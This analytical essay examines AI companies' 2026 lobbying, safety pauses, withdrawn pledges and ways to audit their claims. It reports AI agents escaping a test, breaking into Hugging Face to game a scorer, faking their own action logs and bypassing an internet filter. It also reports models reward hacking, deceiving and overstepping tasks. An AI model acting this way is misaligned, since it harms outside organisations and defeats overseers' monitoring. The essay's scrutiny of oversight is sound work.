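In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. The group supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safety rules, and it opposes overriding state AI laws without a strong federal replacement. The first candidates it advertised for included two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, who had fought a federal ban on state AI laws, and Pete Ricketts, who wanted tighter controls on chip exports. Those controls would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so only the group's support for Blackburn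 clearly favours more regulation of Anthropic itself.

Meta committed about $65 million to its own political committees, which support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. Google's spending on AI bills is harder to trace, because trade groups such as Chamber of Progress lobby for many companies on many subjects. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying, and Meta reported about $26 million. These reports reveal little about the companies' positions, because they list the bills and topics each company discussed but not which side it took.

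### OpenAI's call for national rules

In the 9 September 2026 post that endorsed the California bills, Lehane also asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the request to OpenAI's concern that AI could accelerate its own development, and to the agents that had gone rogue. The rules would apply to the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems and would include common tests, independent assessments and incident reports.

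In the post, Lehane encouraged states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and he did not say that the federal rules should replace state laws. But he referred readers to the company's June blueprint for details. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) explicitly says that once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, Congress should also override state laws on the same risks. States would keep their powers over matters such as child protection and electricity. The plan would therefore have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, at least where they cover the same risks, although OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the main requirements of those laws first.

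The blueprint is a much better offer than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to remove state laws in return for a voluntary scheme. It includes annual audits, enforceable penalties and protection for whistleblowers, and it rejects a blanket shield from liability. Its weak point is enforcement before release. A federal centre would evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

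Amodei went further in June and asked for a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety standards. Under OpenAI's plan, a state probably could not adopt such a power, because the federal law would already cover the subject. The national rules might therefore be stricter than today's state laws but still prevent states from passing stricter ones later.

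OpenAI had political reasons to prefer this route. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described Lehane's state campaign in May as a backup plan after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation had stalled. Illinois legislators based SB 315 on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists who wanted a "de facto" national standard, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). If states copy one another, a company has only one set of rules to follow, and Congress has a ready-made text to adopt.

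The plan soon changed, however. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned states against "policy creep" beyond three common elements and against conducting technical reviews better left to federal experts. Eight weeks later, Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 on independent assessments. He admitted that OpenAI had not backed some of them before and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face had also become public in the meantime, which would have made the July position hard to defend whatever OpenAI believed.

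### Protection or restraint

In September Vice President Vance called the companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. A company that wants protection from competitors and one that wants restraint may both ask for regulation, but they should prefer different terms. A company worried about start-ups would want the rule to cover them, impose duties that it already meets and its rivals do not, and be weakly enforced against itself. It would also lose interest once the rule became a burden. A company that wanted restraint would support exempting developers too small to be dangerous, accept duties that hurt it more than its rivals, agree to enforcement by outsiders, and keep supporting the law after it took effect.

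SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law does little to keep small companies out. Amodei said he did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", and the exemption for smaller developers was one reason he preferred the bill to SB 1047. The exemption counts against the theory that Anthropic wanted to block start-ups, but Anthropic's serious competitors are other large laboratories, which the law covers.

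Anthropic had to change little to comply with the law. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Backs SB 53* that the company said it already followed practices like those the law requires, and that a legal duty would stop rivals from abandoning theirs to gain an edge. Anthropic could have made that argument out of sincere concern or as strategy, so its endorsement is weak evidence of either.

Enforcement is also weak for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Whistleblower protection may matter more, since it gives the public a source of information that managers don't control.

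SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has applied since January 2026. Anthropic did not ask for its repeal, and in June Amodei called for rules that went "beyond transparency". The company had argued that SB 53 would stop its rivals from weakening their commitments. But the law lets a developer revise its published safety framework if it explains the change, and in February Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development.

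In August 2026, after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law, even though it had declined to endorse it (Fortune, 2026). One addition would require a developer to promptly notify any organisation whose security its models had breached without permission. OpenAI's own agents had just done this to Hugging Face, so the company might well have to perform the duty it was proposing. An expert told Fortune that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive. The request is still better evidence of restraint than support for a duty that OpenAI already met comfortably would be.

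Illinois's SB 315 does somewhat better on these tests. Akerman, a law firm, estimates that it covers perhaps a dozen companies, because it applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue and a very high level of computing power. Start-ups are exempt, as are businesses that only use the models. But among the companies it covers, a fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue from the smaller ones. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a developer just over the threshold, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. The audit would therefore be a smaller expense, relative to revenue, for the bill's two best-known supporters than for a company trying to catch up with them.

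SB 315 gives outsiders more power than SB 53 does. An independent auditor can examine whatever it reasonably needs, and the attorney general can read the auditor's report. A company that used its safety promises mainly for publicity would have more reason to oppose the bill than one that had always kept them, so support for SB 315 is better evidence of sincerity than an essay in favour of transparency.

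The amendments make Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the law weaker evidence. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that negotiations with Anthropic and others moved the law's start from 2027 to 2028 and led to a clarification that it creates no civil liability. A new audit regime may need the extra year to find competent auditors, but the delay also means that Anthropic and OpenAI could receive credit for the law for over a year before it requires anything of them. Nobody can yet know whether they will still support it when an auditor finds fault with them.

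On the public record for SB 813, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sought the kind of immunity that the bill's first version offered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that a developer could have defended itself against an injury claim by showing that a private body had certified its model. Apart from the sponsor, the only registered supporters were 21 individuals. Legislators later removed the defence, and both companies endorsed the bill without it. This is evidence that they were not planning to use certification to escape lawsuits, although they may simply have doubted that such a defence could pass.

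### The political price of Anthropic's positions

Anthropic's support for state laws drew opposition in Washington. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". A costlier conflict came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, alleging that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, and a federal judge temporarily blocked part of the government's action that month.

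The disputed contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's annual run rate at the time. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the wider damage could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions, because other customers might also leave. Greater harm strengthened the case for an immediate court order, so his estimate should be treated with some caution. The company's revenue then grew several times over during the year, which suggests that the government's hostility did no lasting commercial damage. The dispute also brought Anthropic favourable publicity and new users.

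Anthropic's refusal is still some evidence that it didn't adopt its restrictions only for appearances, since it kept them after the government threatened it. But the dispute was about how customers may use a finished model. A company can refuse to supply autonomous weapons and still oppose every limit on how fast it improves its models, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a slower pace.

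According to a notice from Anthropic, the government has also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would be a mistake to count this as harm the company suffered for its opinions without evidence that they caused it, since export controls normally depend on what a product can do and who might obtain it.

The criticism from Sacks and others is more relevant to whether Anthropic is sincere about regulation. Political backlash can show a company's sincerity only if the company expected it, and in September 2025 Anthropic may not have foreseen how strongly the White House would react to its support for SB 53. By 2026 it knew, but it still gave $20 million to a group fighting the administration's approach, endorsed SB 315, and then backed SB 813 and AB 1405. A company that valued regulation only as a way to look responsible could have stopped at SB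 53 and repaired its relations with the government.

This persistence is moderately good evidence that Anthropic wants the rules it asks for. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motive, because a company that expected those rules to hamper its competitors would also have put up with some hostility to get them. The bills Anthropic supported have so far required little that it was not already doing, and none lets a regulator hold back a model that Anthropic wants to sell.

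## Pauses the companies announced and pledges they withdrew

No state law that the companies endorsed lets a regulator stop a training run, so in 2026 the developers themselves decided when to stop, for how long, and what to tell the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each announced a pause or delay for safety reasons. A pause is better evidence of caution than an essay if the company loses something by pausing. But a company may also pause because a system is broken, an incident has embarrassed it, or a product is not ready.

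### What stopped and what continued

The main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were:

| Company and dates in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and work on products | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same attack, and signs that Astra had dangerous cyber skills | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and tests | OpenAI restarted the run |
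| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the internet during training | Training, testing and internal tool use of the most capable models | Work with less capable models | OpenAI fixed the gap and tested its defences |
| OpenAI, announced 28 September | Poor results in internal safety tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later GPT-6 models | OpenAI dropped the release |
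| Anthropic, August | Claude models broke into three organisations | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Most training | Evaluations resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | The same break-ins | Higher-risk training environments | Other training | Most had resumed by 31 August |

OpenAI's summer pause was narrower than the headline *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) suggests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (RL) on the company's latest models intended for release. In RL, a model practises tasks and training rewards its successful attempts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

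OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. The hold therefore lasted at least ten days, or about five and a half weeks if it began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so this hold did not delay the version OpenAI began releasing on 3 September.

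The September pause covered more work but was shorter. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused its other work with its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reported that the company would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences to look for others. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date as 1 October.

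OpenAI announced this pause within days but did not disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days, but someone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause lasted 33.

Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had paused some training. But *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged Anthropic's training pause smaller than OpenAI's and noted that the company had said little about it. Anthropic said only that the pause lasted "several weeks" and did not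 say what share of its training had stopped.

The halt to cyber evaluations may not have slowed Anthropic's model development. These evaluations measure what a model can do, so if training continues without them, the company knows less about the model it is building. The halt would have delayed Anthropic only if the company had refused to release a model until the tests were complete.

Meta delayed the release of its Muse AI agent. The Indian Express reported that Zuckerberg said the company did so because it was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", and that it had not demanded that rivals do the same.

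Almost all of this record comes from the companies' own disclosures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra. The official confirmed only what OpenAI had said and had not inspected the company's training.

The September pause left better evidence. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while attacking the company's own defences. The Brotli project has since published a record of the flaw and updated its software. Outsiders can see from this that OpenAI did real security work, but not that it had stopped training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards,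 but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figure. We can roughly estimate the cost of idle computers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. If a run of that size stopped for two weeks, and an hour on each chip was worth $3 (an assumed price), the lost time would be worth about $100 million. That is roughly one day of OpenAI's revenue, which one report put at a little over $40 billion a year in August. The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

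The new monitoring may use more computing power than the pause wasted. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run its models in the work it monitors. Over a year, this equals ten extra weeks of the same work, or five times what a two-week halt would waste. Permanently using this much computing power for monitoring would be better evidence of a change in priorities than a short pause, if outsiders could confirm it.

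Lost sales are harder to estimate because OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how late it was. If the delay was three weeks and Astra would add $4 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue, a tenth of the August rate, the lost sales would come to about $230 million. Some customers would have bought later, which makes the loss smaller, but others may have gone to a rival and stayed.

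Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned. OpenAI still had new products to sell when it dropped the release, because the model Astra was due to succeed was less than four weeks old and OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time. OpenAI also plans to keep Astra's underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so the company did not lose everything it had spent on building the model.

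Anthropic's most measurable sacrifice began in April, months before it disclosed the break-ins, when it started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams also stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year (also an assumption) and spent ten weeks on this, their time was worth about $14 million, or roughly 0.1% of the company's second-quarter revenue. The missing features may have cost it more, although revenue grew very quickly that quarter.

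The cost to Meta depends on how long it waited and what it expected the agent to earn, and Zuckerberg's remark settles neither.

### Why each company stopped

A pause shows a company's willingness to give up some of its lead for safety only if the company could have continued without much risk to itself. Continuing would have been risky for OpenAI in July, because its agents had broken into another company and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and stricter laws. Even a developer that cared only about profit would have stopped its riskiest training until it had repaired its defences. The two-week halt is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the fault seriously, but weak evidence that it would slow down without such a fault.

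Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed its August measures were part of a broader tightening as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in. The sequence of events partly supports this. OpenAI restricted some uses of its models immediately after the attack, then added further monitoring on 7 August, when it determined that Astra, which was not involved in the attack, might have critical cyber capabilities. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge was more sceptical, describing the announcement as "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak.

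The hold on the largest run comes closer to giving up a lead. OpenAI had resumed smaller runs by then, but wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended before going ahead with the largest. The hold was also partly a repair, because OpenAI was still installing the new security controls. The September pause was almost entirely a repair, since OpenAI had just learned of a specific gap and restarted soon after fixing it.

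GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready for release when OpenAI shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking first. These are safety problems, but they would also make it a bad product, because a customer who gives an agent a long task needs to know what it did. The decision therefore does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but otherwise ready to sell.

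OpenAI also had reasons to look careful that week. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. But Asianet Newsable pointed out that OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin and that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day, so a new flagship model would have been useful.

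OpenAI's explanation was also embarrassing. On 1 September it had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because the model was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Four weeks later it admitted that the next version had fallen short in this respect. If OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it could have announced an ordinary delay, so the reason it gave is probably true.

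Anthropic took some precautions months before it disclosed them. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that managed them. The delay in disclosure makes publicity an unlikely motive for these decisions. But Anthropic chose when to disclose them, and by late August it needed to show that it had been careful before the break-ins.

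Both steps also improved Anthropic's product. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating. Training on those would have wasted money and produced a worse model, so even a company with no interest in safety might have fixed them. Freezing changes to the environments is also different from stopping training.

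Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next flagship model is the clearest candidate for a pause that gives up a lead. Amodei did not tie the delay to a specific incident or weakness, so Anthropic was apparently not fixing a fault or responding to an embarrassment. An outsider would still have to rule out a shortage of chips or an unfinished design as the cause.

With the words "and for us", Zuckerberg acknowledged that the delay served Meta's own interests. An agent that harmed its users would have hurt Meta's business, so the delay is consistent with his view that companies have commercial reasons to be careful. The delay is not evidence that Meta would hold back a profitable model that mainly endangered other people.

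### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not provide the safeguards those models required. Axios summarised this as a commitment to pause "if capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them". From October 2024, an exception allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

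Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to stop. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued with weaker ones.

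This argument has some merit. If the most careful developer stops, less careful ones build the most advanced models, and the one that stopped may lose both its influence and the chance to study such systems. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. The pledge constrained Anthropic little then, because its models were far from needing the strictest safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it when it had become more likely to constrain the company heavily. A company that had never meant to keep the pledge might have done this, but so might one that had expected governments or rivals to adopt similar rules and found by 2026 that they had not.

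Laboratories are also least likely to meet the new condition when the race is close. Suppose three laboratories are within a month of one another and the next model from each is dangerous. None has a significant lead, so a policy like Anthropic's would not require any of them to stop. Under the old policy, a laboratory without adequate safeguards would have had to stop by default, and could have continued only by using the exception to lower its requirements.

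Still, the open withdrawal counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. A company that planned to ignore its pledge could have left the text alone and judged every model to be adequately protected. Anthropic instead changed the policy in public and accepted the criticism. However, its later promises are less credible because outsiders have seen it revise a major commitment.

### Promises the company judges for itself

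Amodei made a new promise on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure.

Amodei's promise goes further than the RSP because it makes no exception for a close competitor. If a rival were only weeks behind and Anthropic was unsure that its next model was safe, the promise would require Anthropic to wait and the RSP would not. Outsiders will learn which one Anthropic follows only if that happens.

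It would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken the promise, though, because the company decides how much confidence is enough. It could wait a week or a year before a release and claim that either was as long as necessary. A chief executive who did not mean the promise would be about as likely to make it as one who did, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The share sale affects how expensive the promise would be to keep. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion, so it has less need for quick revenue. But its shares rose more than 34% on the first day, bringing its market value to around $2 trillion, and a 5% fall would cost shareholders about $100 billion. If Anthropic holds back a finished and profitable model despite that pressure, that will be much stronger evidence than Amodei's words.

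The absence of a pause is also hard to interpret when the company decides whether one is needed, because a strict company and a lenient one could publish identically worded pledges. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous enough to require a pause. A strict company would have a 90% chance of pausing if the model was that dangerous and a 10% chance if it was not. If this company continues, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 5%. A lenient company would have only a 30% chance of pausing for a dangerous model and a 5% chance for a safe one. If it continues, her estimate should fall only to about 24%.

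OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of how strict the company is. On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing Astra two days later. OpenAI had based one test on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of the simulated runs, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests and also decided that failing to refuse about one attempt in twelve was acceptable, given the model's other safeguards.

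A company can also sincerely believe it has met its own condition for resuming and be wrong. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August after deciding that its new security requirements were in place. Its August measures included controls to isolate higher-risk work from the internet, but twenty-three days after the restart, an agent in a training run reached the internet. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

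Close cases are also a problem, because a small difference in judgement decides whether the condition is met. METR calculated that Anthropic's August figure for how much its research had accelerated fell just short of the threshold for new duties.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It treats full safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a goal to work towards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model can advance, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviewers can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but they answer to the organisation that wants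 to train and release the model.

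## What independent evidence would require

The best precedent for an outside check on a developer's own account is the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine its records, so readers can compare its report with theirs.

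### The Hugging Face investigation

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days after the attack peaked. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

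On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoken in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact any non-public information. The investigators reported that the text discloses any redaction important to their conclusions.

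The two reports agree on the main events but stress different motives. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), names agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answer to any of their tasks within hours of setting up a shared message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's summary also mentions this motive, but less prominently.

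The difference matters because the agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had successfully faked, all on a small scale. Altered records could mislead the people who monitor a model, which is a different problem from cheating on a test by looking up answers.

OpenAI's account covers events that the investigators could not examine, and some of it is embarrassing. OpenAI admits that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these missed warnings its headline. They are probably real, since OpenAI had little reason to invent them,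 but outsiders cannot tell whether there were others.

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate, and how well the company had investigated itself. METR had published its own list of questions for such an inquiry in July. According to The Decoder, it included whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. On those questions, the public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI also says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The investigators thought this kind of safeguard would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing it was outside their scope.

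The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

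### Incidents that outsiders learned about late

The Hugging Face attack became public within days because another company noticed it. Other incidents took longer. One that gave access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June 2026, but Australia's government received no report of it until September. Google confirmed an incident of its own only after the press reported it.

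These delays make a period with few reported incidents hard to interpret. If incidents typically become public three months after they happen, a count made at the end of September will miss most of those since June, and developers will seem to have become safer recently even if nothing has changed. A company's confirmation of a press report is also weaker evidence of openness than an unprompted disclosure, because the company can no longer keep the incident secret.

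If a developer inflates an automation figure or announces a broader pause than it carries out, the error harms no outside company that could expose it, so someone would have to look for it deliberately.

### A check on automation claims

A check on a figure such as Anthropic's 26% should start before the month the figure covers. The laboratory and an outside assessor would agree on what counts as a task, how much weight each task gets and what it means for AI to lead one, then publish those definitions. The definitions would need worked examples that settle difficult cases, such as whether Claude still leads a task if an engineer rejects its first plan or rewrites a tenth of its code.

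The assessor would then draw the tasks at random from a complete list. The Hugging Face investigation shows why the company should not choose them. OpenAI first gave the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They significantly expanded and revised their report as they received more data.

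They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, but that the set recorded only slightly more than 90% of it, because many transcripts were missing parts. An assessor of automation could similarly pick 100 experiments from the computing cluster's logs and check whether each belongs to a task on the list. If many do not, the list leaves out part of the laboratory's work. Using the cluster's logs rather than the agents' transcripts would also guard against agents that misreport what they did.

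A fairly small sample would be enough. If AI leads a share p of the tasks and the assessor samples n of them, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 tasks and a share of 26%, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 22% and 30%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 tasks. This calculation is valid only if the tasks are independent, but tasks from one person tend to resemble each other. With 20 tasks from each of 20 researchers, and a correlation of 0.1 between tasks from the same researcher, the margin would grow to about 7 points. Taking a few tasks from many people is therefore better.

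A disputed definition can cause a much larger error. In the bell-curve example used earlier for Anthropic's index, moving the rater's standard by a quarter of a level changed the August figure from 26% to 13% or 44%, depending on the direction. Sampling 10,000 tasks would cut the random error to less than one percentage point but would not reduce the error from the definition.

Two people should rate each task without knowing the laboratory's score or each other's. Anthropic has Claude do the rating, and the investigators' experience with Sol is a reason to prefer human raters. If each rating takes an hour, rating 400 tasks twice would take 800 hours, or about five months of one person's work. A company the size of Anthropic could easily afford that, so confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost.

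The assessor should publish how often the raters disagreed. If each rater labels 26% of tasks "leads" and they agree on 84% of all tasks, then both chose "leads" for only 18% of tasks and at least one did for 34%. That range shows readers how much the headline figure depends on judgement. The 84% should also be compared with the 62% agreement expected if both raters had assigned the label at random to 26% of tasks.

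The same tasks would show how to correct the laboratory's automatic rater, which could then keep scoring far more work than people can read. For example, the AI rater might recognise 90% of the tasks that the human raters put at "leads", but also give that label to 12% of the others. If the true share was 18%, it would report

0.90 × 18% + 0.12 × 82% = 26%

Even a rater that is right about nearly nine tasks in ten can overstate the share of tasks that AI leads by almost half, because AI leads only a minority of them. The assessor would have to repeat the comparison regularly, since each new model might write its records differently or rate them by a different standard.

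### Measuring uplift inside a laboratory

An audited automation share would still not measure how much faster the laboratory works. Companies have mostly estimated the speedup by asking their staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's conclusion in February rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on unpublished evidence. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and none had reported a given effect, up to 17% of the staff could plausibly have experienced it.

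Comparing heavy users of AI with light users doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because enthusiasts may be faster anyway or have work that suits the tools. Randomly assigning access removes this bias. A laboratory could do this without taking AI away from anyone, by giving a new internal model to a random half of its teams a month before the rest. The assessor would then compare how long the two groups took to finish projects whose goals the teams had set beforehand. If four successive models each made research 15% faster than the one before, research would become about 1.75 times as fast.

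The difficulty is that small gains need large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of k times, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (ln k)²

projects, where s measures how much the length of projects varies on a logarithmic scale. A value of 0.8 means that about two thirds of projects take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as the typical one.

| Speed-up to detect | Projects needed in each group |
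|---|---|
| 2 times | about 21 |
| 1.5 times | about 61 |
| 1.15 times | about 514 |

A trial comparing projects done with and without AI could detect a doubling with a few dozen projects. But researchers would resist it, and METR has already seen developers withhold tasks they did not want to do without AI. A staggered release would be easier to accept but would need about a thousand projects. A laboratory might reach that number by counting small projects, although these are weaker evidence about research as a whole.

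Teams also affect each other. Those with the new model may share code it writes with teams that lack it, which hides some of the gain. They may also run so many experiments that other teams wait longer for computing power, which exaggerates the gain.

When a laboratory's engineers work faster, its overall progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much each input matters, so an assessor would need the laboratory's own figures.

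Mowshowitz lists the records that METR used for this purpose at Anthropic, which included computing power for training, the number of staff, the efficiency of algorithms, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. Such records help to rule out other explanations. For example, a laboratory's computing power might grow fourfold in a year while better algorithms triple what it gets from each unit, so that its effective computing power grows 12-fold. If capability depends on the logarithm of effective computing power, doubling the pace of progress requires growth of 12 × 12, or 144-fold, in the following year. If physical computing power still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to improve 36-fold, which on the same logarithmic scale is more than three times as fast as the year before.

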